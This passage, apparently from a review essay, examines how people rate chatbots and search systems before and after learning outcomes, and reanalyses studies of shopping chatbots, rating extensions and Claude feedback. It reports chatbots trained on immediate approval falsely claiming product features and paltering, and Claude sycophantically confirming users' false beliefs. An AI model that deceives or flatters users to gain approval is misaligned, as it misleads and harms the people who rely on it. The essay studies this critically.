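Wu and colleagues also didn't tell participants whether a query was good, so people had to judge from the results. For the factual searches, they put the one useful page near the top of the list for some people and near the bottom for others. The second ratings were consistently higher when the useful page was near the top, but the difference wasn't significant for any of the five queries. The share of opened pages that people considered useful was a better predictor. The larger that share, the higher they rated the query afterwards (correlations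 of 0.57 for factual searches and 0.61 for open-ended ones).

So ratings may change less when people have to find and interpret the evidence themselves than when they are simply told whether the answer was correct. The search experiment is far too small to settle this, but it is relevant to everyday use, where nobody tells people whether a chatbot was right.

Earlier studies of computerised library catalogues found that people often said they were happy with poor results. Some researchers called these responses "false positives". As early as the 1970s, researchers disagreed about whether to judge a search system by its users' satisfaction. Soergel (1976), in *Is user satisfaction a hobgoblin?*, argued that a better measure was how much the system improved people's performance on the task that had led them to search.

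Searchers can see what a system found but not what it missed. Hoenkamp and Van Vugt (2001), in *The Influence of Recall Feedback in Information Retrieval on User Satisfaction*, tried showing people how much was missed. They gave 32 people 24 searches each on an imitation search engine. Some of the results came with a pie chart that supposedly showed *recall*, the share of all the relevant documents that the engine had found. The researchers made up the charts so they could vary the recall figure without changing the results.

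The charts had very little effect on satisfaction, which depended mainly on whether people had found what they needed. They rated their satisfaction with the documents 9.2 on an 11-point scale when they had, and 4.2 when they hadn't. When a single document was enough, people were just as satisfied if the chart suggested that the engine had missed most of the relevant documents. But a high figure on the chart raised satisfaction when the task was to find every relevant document, and a low one reduced it somewhat when people hadn't found what they needed.

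This is a reasonable way to respond. Someone who wants a company's home page and has found it loses nothing if the engine missed a hundred other pages about it, but a lawyer looking for every relevant case could lose a great deal. Soergel had similarly argued that recall is unimportant in many searches and vital in others.

The result also suggests that news about a system's performance may have little effect on ratings if it doesn't bear on what the user wanted. Learning that a reply was wrong is nearly always relevant, at least when the user wanted a correct answer. However, each participant gave only one set of ratings per search, so Hoenkamp and Van Vugt compared different searches and didn't measure how much anyone's opinion of the same results changed.

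Kelly, Shah and colleagues (2008) studied feedback again in *Effects of performance feedback on users' evaluations of an interactive IR system* ("IR" stands for information retrieval). In *Methods for Evaluating Interactive Information Retrieval Systems with Users*, Kelly (2009) wrote that such ratings need checking because people tend to use the high end of the scale when they evaluate computer systems, and their ratings correlate only slightly with measured performance. Kelly also warned that false feedback, such as an invented pie chart, is deception, so researchers should explain it to participants at the end of the study.

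### Is it because the mistake came from a machine?

Warren and colleagues connect the sharp loss of trust with *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to lose trust in an algorithm quickly after seeing it make a mistake. They cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose subtitle describes people as "erroneously" avoiding algorithms after seeing them err. Avoiding an algorithm is erroneous only if the alternative is no better. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about plants and asks an experienced gardener instead may be making a good choice.

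The chatbot experiment can't show whether people were averse to algorithms in this sense. It included no human adviser who made the same mistake, and participants didn't have to choose between the chatbot and anything else. They might have lost just as much trust in a shop assistant who told them to water a snake plant every day. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the same replies came from a human expert, much as Cheng and colleagues varied the label on sycophantic advice.

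People's reactions may also depend on who corrects the mistake. In the screenshot experiment, the researchers corrected it, and the chatbot had no chance to respond. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) compared outside corrections with corrections from the chatbot itself. The 120 participants spent about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite food. During a conversation about health, Drew made a false statement, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After some more small talk, a third of the participants received a correction from Drew, a third from a web page and a third from another chatbot, Dr. Kerry, which the researchers presented as an expert.

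All three corrections reduced belief in the false statement about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness 5.59 on a seven-point scale when Drew corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did. Ratings of Drew's expertise followed the same pattern. Some participants said that correcting itself made Drew seem more honest, and others treated the original statement as an innocent mistake.

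Sen and Lee's experiment can't establish their conclusion that self-correction didn't damage the chatbot's credibility, because they measured trustworthiness and expertise only once, at the end, and had no group in which Drew made no mistake. Trust in Drew might have fallen in all three groups, but by less when it corrected itself. They do cite an experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people considered agents that corrected their own errors more capable than agents that made none, though those agents helped people with tasks rather than befriending them.

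It can be reasonable to rate a chatbot higher for correcting itself, because one that catches its own mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't. But in this experiment, the researchers had planned both the mistake and the correction. Participants who took the correction as a sign that Drew checked its facts were crediting it with an ability the experiment hadn't tested.

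## What happens when people see the consequence of following the answer?

When people act on a chatbot's advice and then learn that it led them to the wrong purchase, their satisfaction drops sharply. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, people rated two chatbots about equally before the reveal. Afterward, one chatbot's average rating fell by more than a point on a five-point scale, while ratings of the other, which gave more truthful advice, stayed almost the same.

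### The shopping task

The researchers recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person completed one of ten shopping tasks, which took about five minutes and paid $1.10. For each task, ten people used one chatbot and ten used the other, so each chatbot had 100 users.

Both chatbots were versions of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers had trained the immediate-feedback chatbot to please a simulated customer at the end of the conversation, and the hindsight chatbot to please a simulated customer who also knew something about how the purchase turned out.

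The task had seven steps:

1. The participant saw the products in an online store, without their features, and a requirement such as 8K resolution.
2. The participant asked the chatbot about the required feature or the price, or went straight to a decision.
3. In a second round, the participant could ask the question they had skipped.
4. The participant bought a product or declined to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.
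5. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. People who hadn't bought anything received no new information.
6. Everyone rated their satisfaction again.
7. Buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

Liang and colleagues scored each participant's result with a measure they call *true utility*:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement
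- for a product that did meet it, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

In one example from the simulated store, two of the three televisions had 8K, and they cost $1,438 and $1,860. A shopper who needed 8K would score 1 for buying the cheaper one and 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77, for buying the other.

A shopper who buys nothing scores 0, even when that is the right choice. If none of the televisions has 8K, for example, 0 is the best possible score, so the average could be below 1 even with perfect advice.

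The researchers also calculated a *regret rate* from the buyers' decisions to keep or return their products.

### Equal first ratings, unequal results

| | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rating shift | −1.09 | +0.02 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company comparing the chatbots on first ratings alone would have found no meaningful difference. If anything, it would have picked the one that left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

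Second ratings of the immediate-feedback chatbot also varied much more than the first (standard deviation 1.55 points, up from 0.94), as you would expect if some buyers got good news and others bad.

The paper doesn't state how many people bought an unsuitable product, but the utility scores make it possible to work this out approximately. For the immediate-feedback chatbot, the mean was −0.16 and the standard deviation 0.87, so the average of the squared scores was

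0.87² + 0.16² ≈ 0.78

A squared score is 0 for someone who bought nothing and at most 1 for anyone else, so at least 78 of the 100 users bought something. Combining this figure with the mean shows that about half of the 100 users bought a product that didn't meet the requirement. For the hindsight chatbot, the same method puts this share between 6% and 15%.

If the whole fall in satisfaction came from the half who had bought unsuitable products, their ratings must have dropped by about 2.2 points on average. The drop was larger if satisfied buyers raised their ratings. In the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, overall impressions fell by 1.85 points when people learned that a reply was wrong. The comparison is rough because the two experiments asked different questions, but people may well react more strongly to a mistake that has spoiled their own decision.

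At most about 15% of the hindsight chatbot's buyers had an unsuitable product, but the regret rate was 23%. So some people presumably returned products that met the requirement, perhaps because they thought they had paid too much.

First ratings correlated with utility only for the hindsight chatbot (p = .0005, versus p = .47 for the other). Liang and colleagues call this correlation strong, but a small p-value shows only that a correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. If they calculated it across the chatbot's 100 users, the correlation was about 0.34, so first ratings accounted for roughly 12% of the variation in utility.

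A likely explanation is that shoppers are pleased to hear that a product has what they need. A truthful chatbot says this mostly to people who go on to make good purchases, so high ratings tend to accompany high utility. But a high rating is weak evidence of a good purchase if the chatbot says this to almost everyone.

### Bad luck or bad answers?

Bad luck can't explain much of the fall, because the chatbot had the product details and nothing happened to the products after the purchase.

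In an earlier version of the paper, Liang and colleagues also reported how often the chatbots *hallucinated*, or presented false statements as fact. Across the ten tasks, the rate was 80% for the immediate-feedback chatbot, presumably meaning that eight tasks involved a false statement, and 0% for the hindsight chatbot. The later version omits these figures.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same lead researcher, tested Llama 3 in the same simulated store on a much larger scale. For each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers created three versions of the details for the cheapest of the three products. The required feature was present in one version, absent in another and unspecified in the third. Another language model then classified what the chatbot claimed about the feature.

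| Required feature, according to the product details | Chatbot claimed the product had it, before training | After training on immediate satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The cheapest product would be the ideal purchase if it had the feature, so a false claim about that product is the most likely to please a shopper. False claims about the more expensive products may have been less common.

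The researchers also estimated what the model treated as true, using the probabilities it gave to the answers in a multiple-choice question about the product. They concluded that training had made the model less likely to report the facts, rather than worse at identifying them.

When the product details don't mention a feature, a chatbot that says the product has it is presenting a guess as a fact. A shopper who later learns that the feature is missing has been unlucky in one sense, but the answer would have been bad even if the guess had turned out to be right.

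Liang and colleagues give an example in which a shopper wants a television that can play 3D films. Two of the three sets can, and the details of the third, which is the cheapest, don't mention it. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that all three could. The one trained on hindsight said that the third set's 3D capability was unspecified and recommended the cheaper of the other two. If a shopper ignored that warning and was disappointed by the third set, it would be much harder to justify lowering the chatbot's rating.

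### What the consequence didn't reveal

A buyer learned whether the chosen product met the requirement, but not whether everything the chatbot had said was true. Liang and colleagues give an example from a version of Llama 2 that they had trained on hindsight. The simulated shopper needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two machines had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot falsely said that only the $950 machine met the requirement, and the shopper bought it.

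A real buyer in this position would learn that the racks were adjustable and would probably stay satisfied, without finding out that a suitable machine cost $180 less. The purchase's utility score of 0.81 reflects this loss. Revealing the correct answer would have shown the buyer the mistake.

True statements can also mislead people. *Machine Bullshit* calls this *paltering* and gives the example of an investment adviser who truthfully says that a fund has produced strong returns but leaves out its high risks. Replies that contained paltering were associated with a fall in utility of 0.49 before training on immediate satisfaction and 0.89 after it. After training, paltering did more harm than claims made without evidence. Someone who learns only that a purchase was unsuitable may not realise that a true but selective statement led them to make it.

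People who bought nothing got even less information. If the chatbot had wrongly told them that no product was suitable, they never found out. Up to 22 of the immediate-feedback chatbot's users and up to 45 of the hindsight chatbot's users could have been in this group. The hindsight chatbot's ratings may therefore have been stable partly because some people had no new information to react to.

The non-buyers can't serve as a no-reveal control because they weren't randomly selected. They may have decided not to buy because they were already unhappy with the advice. Liang and colleagues don't report buyers' and non-buyers' ratings separately, so readers can't tell how much of each average shift came from people who had learned something.

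### How real was the consequence?

Participants spent no money and received no product, so the ratings may understate how angry a real buyer would be. The researchers also chose the requirement, so a participant who failed to get 8K resolution may never have wanted it.

But a real buyer might also have been more forgiving. The task made one feature essential and gave participants no other experience of the product. At home, a buyer might have found the picture excellent without 8K and happily kept the television. The researchers describe the second rating as a measure of long-term satisfaction, but participants gave that rating a few minutes after the first.

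The researchers also limited the conversations by generating the chatbots' replies in advance and letting participants ask only about the required feature and the price. This made the experiment easier to control, but participants couldn't ask whether the chatbot was sure or where its information came from, questions that might have helped a cautious shopper catch a false claim.

Because the replies were fixed, everyone who asked a chatbot the same question in the same task read the same reply, even if it was false. Their ratings weren't independent, so the 100 users of each chatbot provide less evidence than 100 people who had each had a different conversation, and the reported p-values are probably too small. The overall result doesn't depend on one or two unusual tasks, though, because the hindsight chatbot had higher utility and higher second ratings in most of the ten tasks.

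### Testing two ratings from the same people

Liang and colleagues seem to have tested the change in ratings as if the first and second ratings came from different people. For the immediate-feedback chatbot, a test of this kind divides the average fall by the uncertainty in the difference between two separate groups of 100:

t = 1.09 / √((0.94² + 1.55²) / 100) ≈ 6.0

This gives the p-value in the paper, 4 × 10⁻⁹. The same calculation for the hindsight chatbot gives the reported p-value of 0.90.

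Because each person rated twice, the usual method is a *paired* test, which uses the average and spread of the individual changes in rating. If people who gave high first ratings also tended to give high second ratings, the changes vary less, and the test gives stronger evidence of a fall in ratings.

A paired test would give weaker evidence if the people who were most satisfied at first became the least satisfied later, which could happen if a false promise first pleased them and then disappointed them. Even in the most extreme case, the standard deviation of the shifts would be 0.94 + 1.55 = 2.49 points and t would still be about 4.4, so the conclusion that ratings fell doesn't depend on the choice of test.

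For the hindsight chatbot, the test found no evidence that ratings changed (p = 0.90), but this doesn't prove that they stayed the same. By the researchers' own method, the average shift could plausibly have been anywhere from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.3. That range rules out a fall close to the 1.09 points found for the other chatbot.

The hindsight chatbot's users also help make up for the lack of a control group that re-rated answers without seeing the outcome. They went through the same steps and answered the same questions twice, and their average rating hardly changed. Rating a second time therefore doesn't seem to lower ratings by itself in this task.

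### An older test in which no change means success

Researchers who study recommender systems, which suggest books, films or products, have used a similar two-step test for about twenty years. Bilgic and Mooney (2005) introduced it to compare different ways of explaining a book recommendation. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, set out the steps:

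1. A person reads the explanation and rates the item.
2. The person tries the item.
3. The person rates the item again.

They subtract the second rating from the first, so a positive result means that approval fell, the opposite of the rating shift defined earlier.

The explanation is meant to help people judge whether they will like the item. If someone expects to give a book 4 out of 5 and still gives it 4 after trying it, the explanation has worked. If the rating drops to 2, the explanation oversold the book, and if it rises to 5, the explanation undersold it. A successful explanation therefore produces an average shift close to zero. An explanation that merely persuades people to buy would produce high first ratings that fall once people try the item.

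The same goes for a book that the reader won't enjoy. If an explanation leads someone to expect to rate the book 2, and their second rating is 2, it has saved them from a bad purchase. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore prefer to test items that people dislike as well as those they like.

An average shift of zero isn't enough, because overselling some books and underselling others can cancel out. Researchers can detect this by looking at the size of each person's shift, whatever its direction. Tintarev and Masthoff also recommend checking how the ratings are distributed and how many people decline to give one. If nearly everyone rates nearly everything 3, researchers can learn little about the explanations from small shifts.

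By this standard, the hindsight chatbot did well and the immediate-feedback chatbot badly oversold its products. But people in the book test rate the item itself, and they are the best judges of whether they like it, while the shoppers rated their satisfaction, which could cover both the product and the chatbot's help. A stable rating also isn't enough without the result, because a consistently useless chatbot could score 2 both times.

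Tintarev and Masthoff used the test on explanations of films and cameras that they had tailored to each person's interests. They expected tailoring to help, but it made people's first ratings less accurate predictors of their second ratings. Tailoring may still have made people more satisfied with the explanations. As with the chatbots, people didn't necessarily prefer the information that helped them most.

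In many of these experiments, people give the second rating without really experiencing the item. Bilgic and Mooney had people read a book's Amazon page instead of the book. By contrast, Loepp, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Item Consumption on Assessment of Recommendations in User Studies*, had people listen to recommended songs or watch recommended short films.

In the music experiment, 21 people rated five songs after seeing only details such as the title, artist and album cover. They then listened to at least 30 seconds of each and rated them again. The average rating rose by 0.59 points on a five-point scale (p = .004). Another 19 people rated the songs only after listening. Their average didn't differ significantly from the first group's second ratings, so there was no clear sign that rating early had changed the later ratings, but with such small groups the comparison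 could easily have missed a modest effect.

In the film experiment, 21 people rated three films based on information that included descriptions by a newspaper writer, then watched them in full and rated them again. Their average rating fell by 0.08 points, which could easily be chance. Loepp and colleagues suggest that the descriptions had given people a good idea of what to expect, while a song's title and cover reveal little about how it sounds.

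After people experience a recommendation, their ratings of it can rise if they had little information beforehand, or stay level if they had a fair description. The large fall in ratings for the immediate-feedback chatbot fits a third situation, where people had received specific but false information.

The film experiment also shows that many individual choices can change while the average stays stable. Before watching, participants picked the film they most wanted to see. After watching all three, 62% picked a different one, although some may have switched because they thought they would otherwise have to watch the same film twice.

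## Do people revise their ratings in everyday use?

Some people do revise their ratings in everyday use, and they lower them more often than they raise them, but the most direct evidence comes from only eight people. In the experiments on shopping and chatbot screenshots, researchers chose the questions and decided what people would learn. Gebreegziabher and colleagues instead let people use chatbots for their own purposes and used the BITE browser extension to ask for a second rating once they might have learned more.

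### How BITE decides when to ask

BITE works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model sorts each conversation into one of nine topics, such as travel, homework or relationships, and ignores anything that doesn't fit. The user then sees a pop-up for rating the conversation from 1 to 5 on usefulness, clarity, harmfulness, relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness.

BITE then watches for a related email in the user's Gmail account. The email has to be on the same topic, and it has to share enough words with the conversation:

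overlap = different words found in both texts / different words found in either text

BITE asks for a second rating if the overlap is above 0.5, which is hard to reach when one text is much longer than the other. If a conversation contains 300 different words and a booking confirmation email contains 100, the overlap can't exceed 100/300, or 0.33, even if every word of the email also appears in the conversation. The rule would miss many short confirmations. It presumably works better for emails that repeat much of the conversation, such as those the chatbot helped to write.

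The second pop-up includes a summary of the user's related activity and asks whether the conversation influenced a decision. Users can also share their browsing history from the time between the two ratings.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues recruited eight regular chatbot users through social media. All were under 35, and five were students. Over two weeks, BITE recorded 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. Participants gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart.

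### Which ratings changed

| What people rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Mean shift | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

The researchers don't report results for usefulness, although the pop-up asked about it.

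People changed their trust rating for 40 of the 71 conversations and lowered it in 32 of those 40. Relevance ratings changed most often, but a third of those changes were increases. Accuracy ratings stayed the same for 48 conversations, perhaps because people often learned nothing new about whether the reply was correct.

The mean shifts seem to cover all 71 conversations, including those with no change. If so, the 29 clarity ratings that fell did so by an average of about 1.8 points (0.75 × 71 / 29), a large drop on a five-point scale.

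### Why people changed their minds

In interviews, participants said they changed their minds about a reply after trying it out, checking it against something else, or going back over the original conversation.

One participant followed a chatbot's recipe that had looked useful, but found parts of it confusing while cooking and looked for help on YouTube. The meal was also smaller than expected. This conversation wasn't among those rated through BITE, but it shows that a reply can seem clear until someone has to follow it. Another participant used a chatbot's travel plan to choose sights and hotels, but changed the schedule and looked elsewhere for hotel prices. People can find part of a reply useful and reject the rest, which a single score can't show.

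The clearest example of checking came from an estate agent who had asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy. The agent emailed the answer to colleagues, "like, 100%, because I was sure of the source". ChatGPT had described a repealed policy as if it still applied, and a colleague wrote back to say it was no longer in force. The agent confirmed this from another source and revised the rating, so the colleague's email had much the same effect as revealing the correct answer.

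Checking could also raise a rating. After discussing a school project with a chatbot, a teaching assistant read several research papers and then gave the conversation higher scores for relevance and accuracy.

Rereading a conversation helped people remember what they had asked and which parts of the reply they had used. It could also change their view without any new facts. One participant said the study's repeated questions made them notice how often the chatbot was overly affirming, and decided not to take its praise too seriously.

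### How many people changed their ratings?

The p-values suggest that only a few people account for some of these changes. All 29 changed clarity ratings fell. If each conversation were a separate piece of evidence, and a changed rating were as likely to rise as to fall, the chance that all 29 would move in the same direction would be

2 × (1/2)²⁹ ≈ 4 in a billion

The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead, which also accounts for the size of each change. If 29 ratings fell and none rose, that test would also give a p-value far below .001, but the reported value is .068. The researchers must therefore have combined each person's ratings and compared people rather than conversations.

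The exact p-values support this. A common approximate version of the test gives .068, the value for clarity, when four people's ratings change and all four fall. It gives .083, the value for harmfulness, when three people's ratings change and all three rise by the same amount. So the 29 falls in clarity ratings probably came from four people, and the 15 rises in harmfulness ratings from three.

Comparing people was right, because one person who becomes more critical of chatbots can lower a dozen ratings. But the approximation is unreliable for such small groups. If four people are each equally likely to raise or lower their ratings, all four will move in the same direction one time in eight, so the exact p-value for clarity would be .125.

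The result for trust may have the same problem. The approximation gives .045 if five people lowered their ratings and one person raised theirs by less than any of the others changed. The exact p-value would then be .0625, just above the usual threshold of .05.

The researchers also tested five different ratings. If none of them had really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be

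1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe the results as exploratory, and the fall in trust should be tested again with more people.

Even a well-established fall in ratings wouldn't show that acting on the advice caused it, because the email only triggers a request for a second rating. The paper also doesn't explain why the gaps between first and second ratings varied fairly little (median 47.9 hours, standard deviation 11.9 hours), even though related emails could arrive within an hour or after a week.

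The study also had no control in which people re-rated answers without a reveal, so some ratings might have fallen anyway. The 71 conversations with a second rating may differ from the 111 without one, a problem for any study that follows up only some answers.

Participants didn't stop using chatbots' advice, though. In daily surveys, they continued to report that they agreed with the replies and acted on them.

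### What people say about their own trust

A larger survey also found that many people had lost trust in chatbots, but it relied on self-reported changes in trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used chatbots. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a large loss.

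About half of the users reported trusting chatbots less than before, but the researchers conclude that hallucinations didn't cause a general loss of trust and that people adjusted their trust to the situation. Some clearly did, such as one person who trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be right.

The 49% who reported no change in trust are hard to interpret, because only 68% of users said they had come across a hallucination. If the other 32% all reported no change, only about a quarter of those who had come across one kept the same level of trust. If the other 32% all reported a loss of trust, that share would be nearly three quarters.

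At least two people also seem to have lost trust in AI when the survey itself showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. That person had learned something about chatbots in general but still didn't know which of those earlier answers had been wrong.

People answered the survey only once, so they had to remember how much they used to trust chatbots. Someone who has since become sceptical may remember having been more trusting, or less, than they were. BITE avoids this problem by recording the first rating when it is given.

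Another 14% of users weren't sure whether they had ever come across a hallucination. "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected," one wrote. People who don't notice a mistake have no reason to lower their rating, however long researchers wait before asking again.

### Thumbs ratings of Claude conversations

Ratings of Claude suggest that people can also stay pleased with a conversation that has misled them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive.

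The researchers used a language model to find conversations that could mislead people in one of three ways:

- **Beliefs:** Claude might confirm a user's unfounded suspicion that the neighbours are spying on them.
- **Values:** Claude might declare a user's partner "toxic" without helping the user work out what matters to them in a relationship.
- **Actions:** Claude might write a message to an ex-partner that the user sends word for word, although it doesn't express what the user wants to say.

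Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems had a higher share of positive ratings than the overall 79.8%. Such conversations are uncommon. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the most common severe problem was severe potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations in a separate sample of about 1.5 million.

Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had actually happened. The share of positive ratings was well below average when users seemed to have acted on distorted values or against their own values, but it was still above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

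Each conversation was rated only once, so the lower approval among people who had seen the results doesn't show that anyone revised a rating, although Anthropic's summary describes the pattern as having "reversed". The researchers compared different conversations, probably with different users. Nobody knows how the people who regretted sending a message would have rated Claude's draft before they sent it, and the people who seemed likely to be misled may never have changed their minds.

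The way the researchers identified harm also explains part of the difference. Signs of a distorted action often included regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who write that are unlikely to give a thumbs up. Signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which usually come from satisfied users.

Timing could matter too. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, while conversations with the potential to mislead also became more common. More of those conversations would therefore come from months when users were giving higher ratings anyway. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across different subjects, but they compared the ratings with the average for the whole period. No month's share of positive ratings exceeded 83.7%, so timing alone could explain a gap of up to about four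 points.

People also choose whether to leave a rating, and may do so mainly when a conversation has gone especially well or badly, so the results don't show how most Claude users felt.

### Harm that the user doesn't notice

In one group of about 50 conversations, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other false ideas that Claude had supported. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret.

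These users might not have lowered their scores if asked to rate the answers again. Someone who has cut off a relative over an imagined plot may be grateful for the AI's warning, and may even raise the rating.

Sharma and colleagues probably missed other cases, because they could detect harm only when users wrote about it in the same conversation. They would not have counted someone who regretted sending a message but never told Claude.

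This is a particular problem for measuring sycophancy. In experiments, flattering replies made people more certain, and if that extra certainty lasts, it will also affect how they judge what happens next.

A simple calculation shows how a second rating can make a more harmful chatbot look better. Suppose a share h of users are harmed, a share r of those users recognise the harm, and each person who recognises it lowers their rating by d points. If nobody else changes their rating, then

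mean Δ = −h × r × d

Suppose one chatbot gives 10% of its users the wrong opening hours for a shop, and they all find out when they arrive. Another convinces 20% of its users that a loyal friend is working against them, and only one in ten of those users ever learns the truth. If everyone who finds out lowers their rating by 2 points, the average rating falls by 0.2 points for the first chatbot and 0.04 for the second. The second chatbot harms twice the share of its users, and harms them more seriously, but its average rating falls only a fifth as much.

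Researchers can reduce the problem by telling people the truth, but only when somebody knows what the right advice would have been.

### Advice without an answer key

About 6% of the Claude conversations in a sample from spring 2026 asked for personal advice, such as whether to accept a job or leave a relationship, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Of the requests for advice, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers and 12% about relationships.

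Someone who leaves a relationship never finds out what would have happened if they had stayed. They may be unhappy a month later and still have made the right choice, so neither they nor a researcher can look up whether the advice was correct.

Claude was also most often sycophantic on some of the subjects where a correct answer is hardest to establish. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of advice conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, spoke frankly and gave only as much praise as an idea deserved. It is possible to assess these qualities without knowing how the advice turned out, but they don't establish that the advice was good. Anthropic writes that what good AI guidance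 means and how to measure it are still open questions.

Another approach is to compare people who receive advice with people who don't. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most were randomly assigned to discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% answered further questions two to three weeks later.

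By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said so. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions, which were about hobbies.

The researchers then asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The wording may explain part of that gap, since the question makes little sense to someone who followed no advice. But the gap was almost the same for advice about hobbies (0.98 points) as for advice about personal problems (1.00).

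Luettgau and colleagues also measured well-being with standard questionnaires. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group. Two to three weeks later, there was no detectable difference between the groups.

People who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than people who didn't, but this was also true in the control group. They may have already been more motivated to change their lives, or more inclined to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

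The trial can't show how people judge harmful advice, because the researchers used a filter to replace potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. They also didn't ask the same question immediately after the conversation and again weeks later, so the trial can't show whether ratings changed. But it shows why a favourable later rating is weak evidence that personal advice worked. A company that surveyed only the people who had followed its chatbot's advice on careers and relationships would have found them fairly satisfied, but couldn't have known that a chat about hobbies did just as much for people's well-being.

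## When is it justified to think less of an answer because it turned out badly?

A bad outcome is a good reason to lower a rating if the rater learns something from it about the answer or its source. The shopper whose television burns out has learned almost nothing about the chatbot, unlike the one whose television lacks 8K. Many real cases are harder to classify because users seldom know what a chatbot based its answer on.

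### Who knew what

Baron and Hershey divide the information about a decision into three kinds, according to who has it:

- Only the decision-maker has *actor information*. A physician may have noticed that a patient was unusually frail, for example.
- Both the decision-maker and the person judging the decision have *joint information*, such as the published death rate for an operation.
- Only the judge has *judge information*, which in these cases is the outcome.

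A judge can properly use an outcome in two ways. The first is as a clue to the information the decision maker had. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle was lost can reasonably suspect that somebody made a bad decision, because they have little else to go on. The second is to estimate chances that will matter in later decisions. Someone who draws a red card from an unfamiliar deck learns something about how many red cards it contains, but they would learn nothing if they knew the deck was an ordinary one and put each card back.

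A judge who already has all the information the decision-maker had, and who knows the odds, cannot use the outcome in either of these ways. If the outcome still affects how good the decision seems, the judge is showing outcome bias.

People who rate chatbots usually see only the question and the reply, not the product table behind the reply, what the model learned in training or whether it checked anything. Because so much of the information available to the chatbot is hidden from raters, outcomes are often fair evidence of an answer's quality. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they know. A chatbot can cause the same problem without such a motive, since training on approval can make its replies sound better informed than they are.

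### Judging decisions when the odds are known

Baron and Hershey tested whether people overuse outcomes by giving them all the relevant information. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One was the decision to go ahead with the heart operation that has an 8% death rate. On average, the students rated the same decision 0.70 points higher when it turned out well than when it turned out badly.

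Each student saw both versions of a case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect of outcomes on ratings. The researchers asked eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still rated successful decisions higher. Four of the eight wrongly believed they had ignored the outcomes.

Readers might still suspect that a real physician knew more than the 8% figure. Another experiment avoided this problem by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

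The bias also affected predictions about the decision-maker, which are closer to trust in a chatbot. In a further experiment, people rated how competent a physician would be in future, from 0 to 100. The instructions said that hospital staff performed the operation and that the physician had no information that participants lacked. The analysis left out anyone who thought outcomes should count, but people still rated physicians 3.4 points higher on average after good outcomes. The effect was small, and people gave both physicians the same rating in 62% of the comparisons.

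In the last experiment, 111 students imagined letting another student draw a card from one of two decks. Both students would get $20 if the card was red. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the other student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the even one. Switching was sensible after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had fewer red cards, but staying made more sense after a red card.

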